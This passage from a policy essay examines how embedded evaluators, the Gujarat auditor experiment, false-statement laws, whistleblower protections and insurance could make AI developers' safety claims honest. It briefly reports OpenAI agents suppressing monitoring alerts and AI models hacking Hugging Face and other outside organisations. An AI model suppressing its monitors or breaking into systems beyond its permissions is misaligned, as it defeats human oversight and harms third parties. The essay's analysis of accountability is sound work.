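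METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to the September promises. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI's role in speeding up AI research, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought, for example, that a survey of how staff used the model was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were looking for a lenient reviewer.

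Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is a weaker choice. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The joint group conflicts with the forum's condition about other business. Anthropic's own test, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it would still be criticising a business partner.

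OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. Besides Apollo and Transluce, it signed METR, to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought all four were good choices but that Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, looked like contract work. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

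Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman had made a specific promise, and two months later OpenAI was offering less without saying so, though a first attempt may reasonably start small.

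Limited access lowers p because p is the product of several chances. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has skipped some of its promised testing. Evaluators can see half of the places where the gap would show, notice it 70% of the time when they look there, and can publish what they find 75% of the time. Then p is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.26, just below the 0.27 at which the company in the simple model would start doing the work. If the evaluators could see everything, p would be about 0.53.

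Limited time also restricts investigators' access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers who investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

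An evaluator that takes no money may still want to be invited back. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but the two plan a broader assessment in early 2027 after the pilot, and OpenAI decides what Transluce sees. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access once the review of the August risk report is finished. Such arrangements can affect which questions even an honest evaluator asks. As a partial remedy, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least learn something from a refusal. It will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI board committee that can halt a release, which could matter more than publication if the committee is willing to use its power.

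### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors who depend on a company for money face a similar problem, and economists have tested a solution in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and a factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

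Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
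- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the factories the researchers had assigned to them, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

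About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group than in the control group, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between factories. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Gujarat already had a large L on paper, and the experiment made it effective by raising p.

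Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to auditors even with some repeat visits. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could pay its assigned auditor to lie. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus, which resembles the "vigilant incentives" in race models, helped on its own.

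AI arrangements are mostly closer to the old Gujarat system:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce's own funders, with OpenAI covering computing |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The developer | The developer |

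The draft bill bans payment that depends on the result, but it still lets the developer choose the evaluator. A bill modelled more closely on the Gujarat experiment would pay evaluators from a levy on developers, assign them from an approved pool, and have a second team repeat some of the tests without warning.

This would be harder to do for AI, though. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings meant that someone was wrong. Two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model by prompting it differently. Gujarat also had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, whereas only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise, so a biosecurity laboratory can't replace an interpretability company. The experiment also relied on a regulator that could close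 a factory, while a bad report from an AI evaluator currently leads to embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit.

### Penalties for false statements

Laws against false claims mainly raise the penalty a company faces if it is caught making one. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The largest developers also break the law if they don't follow their own published safety frameworks, so the state attorney general can enforce promises that were once voluntary. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic earns every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

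New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, including for giving the regulator misleading information. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion, enough to affect a decision about a product launch.

SB 53 also gives a company a reason to promise less, since it can't break a rule it never wrote down. Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for its separate compliance framework, which is what we would expect from a company with this incentive, even if it did need the flexibility. A law with its own minimum requirements would avoid the problem, but it might lock in today's methods.

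#### Investors and consumers

The Securities and Exchange Commission has brought cases over false claims about AI, but mostly simple ones. In 2024, two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025, the agency and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were entering by hand. Investigators could check these claims by looking at what the companies actually ran. A claim like "We test our models rigorously" is much harder to disprove, and American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over language too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, which lawyers call puffery.

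The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive claims to customers. In 2024, it accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners, of exaggerating how well they found weapons in schools. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for violating the order that follows, so lost customers may be the larger part of L. Tom's Guide reported that by early October 2026 the FTC had opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers. The inquiry could raise p more than L, because the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents that outsiders seldom see.

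#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in the biggest test so far of an allegedly empty safety claim. He alleges that OpenAI promised safety while testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up related profits, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. That objection has some force, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's promises were true.

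Bonta is also seeking $2,500 per violation (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him citing 80 known incidents, which would bring the penalty to $200,000 if each counted as one violation. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled. If a million people were misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though a judge could award far less.

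Part of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI, which reported in October that its own agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and later found in a research paper that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that he would have had less evidence if OpenAI had published neither finding.

In the simple model, heavier penalties can silence honest companies too. Suppose outsiders wrongly accuse a careful company one time in ten. With L at 150, the company still earns 43 by making a real claim. With L at 600, it loses 2, so a company that cares only about money would rather say nothing and skip the work. Campaigners have seen something similar with environmental claims and call it "greenhushing".

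Compulsory reporting reduces this problem because a company can't stay quiet about what the law requires it to disclose. Another approach is to protect people who report their mistakes. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that promptly report incidents, while leaving them liable for false statements and for the harm itself.

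### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees can see most of what evaluators can't, so protecting them raises p, the chance that an empty claim is caught. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who comes across a problem in other work may not qualify.

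The list also leaves out outside evaluators such as METR, which Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for contacting through unapproved channels. Embedded evaluators could have filled this gap. But under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, and few people would report a manager under those conditions.

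Federal law is stronger against lies to investors. A 2002 law protects employees of public companies who report securities fraud, and it has applied to Anthropic since its listing. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A Senate bill introduced in 2025 would protect AI whistleblowers more broadly, but it has not become law.

Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 41% of the cases to light in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large. Of the named employees who came forward, 82% said they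 had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Employees of AI companies have more to lose from whistleblowing than most. Someone with $10 million in company shares loses $1 million if their report lowers the share price by 10%. An SEC award on a $100 million penalty would more than cover that loss, but SB 53 pays whistleblowers nothing.

### Liability and insurance

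Liability for harm applies whether or not the company made a safety claim. It falls short after the largest disasters, it is slow, and for most people who suffer a small harm from an AI system, suing costs more than they could recover.

Insurance can turn that distant loss into a yearly bill. If an insurer charges a careless company $10 million a year and a careful one $6 million, the careful company saves $4 million a year whether or not anything goes wrong. The saving rewards real care as long as the insurer can tell the companies apart. An insurer has more reason to try than a certifier does, because it loses money when it misjudges a company's risk. In the 1890s, when electric wiring was new and kept starting fires, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL, whose mark still appears on electrical goods.

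AI insurers have few past claims to learn from, and the models change every few months. An insurer that can't estimate a risk either charges everyone the same, which gives companies no reward for being safer, or refuses to cover it. By early 2026, American insurers could add standard exclusions for generative AI to ordinary business policies. Insurers may also rely on whatever evidence is easiest to collect. If they give a discount for a certificate, companies will get one whether or not it makes their products safer.

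Nuclear power has a system that copes better with rare disasters. Reactor operators in the United States must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, now worth more than $16 billion, if any American reactor has an accident that costs more than its own policy covers. Each operator has a financial reason to care how the others behave. The industry's mutual insurer has used safety ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set premiums, so a bad inspection costs money before any accident happens. The frontier AI companies are few enough to form such a pool, and their investors have enough money to fund it. But Congress created the nuclear pool by law, and in exchange capped what operators would have to pay.
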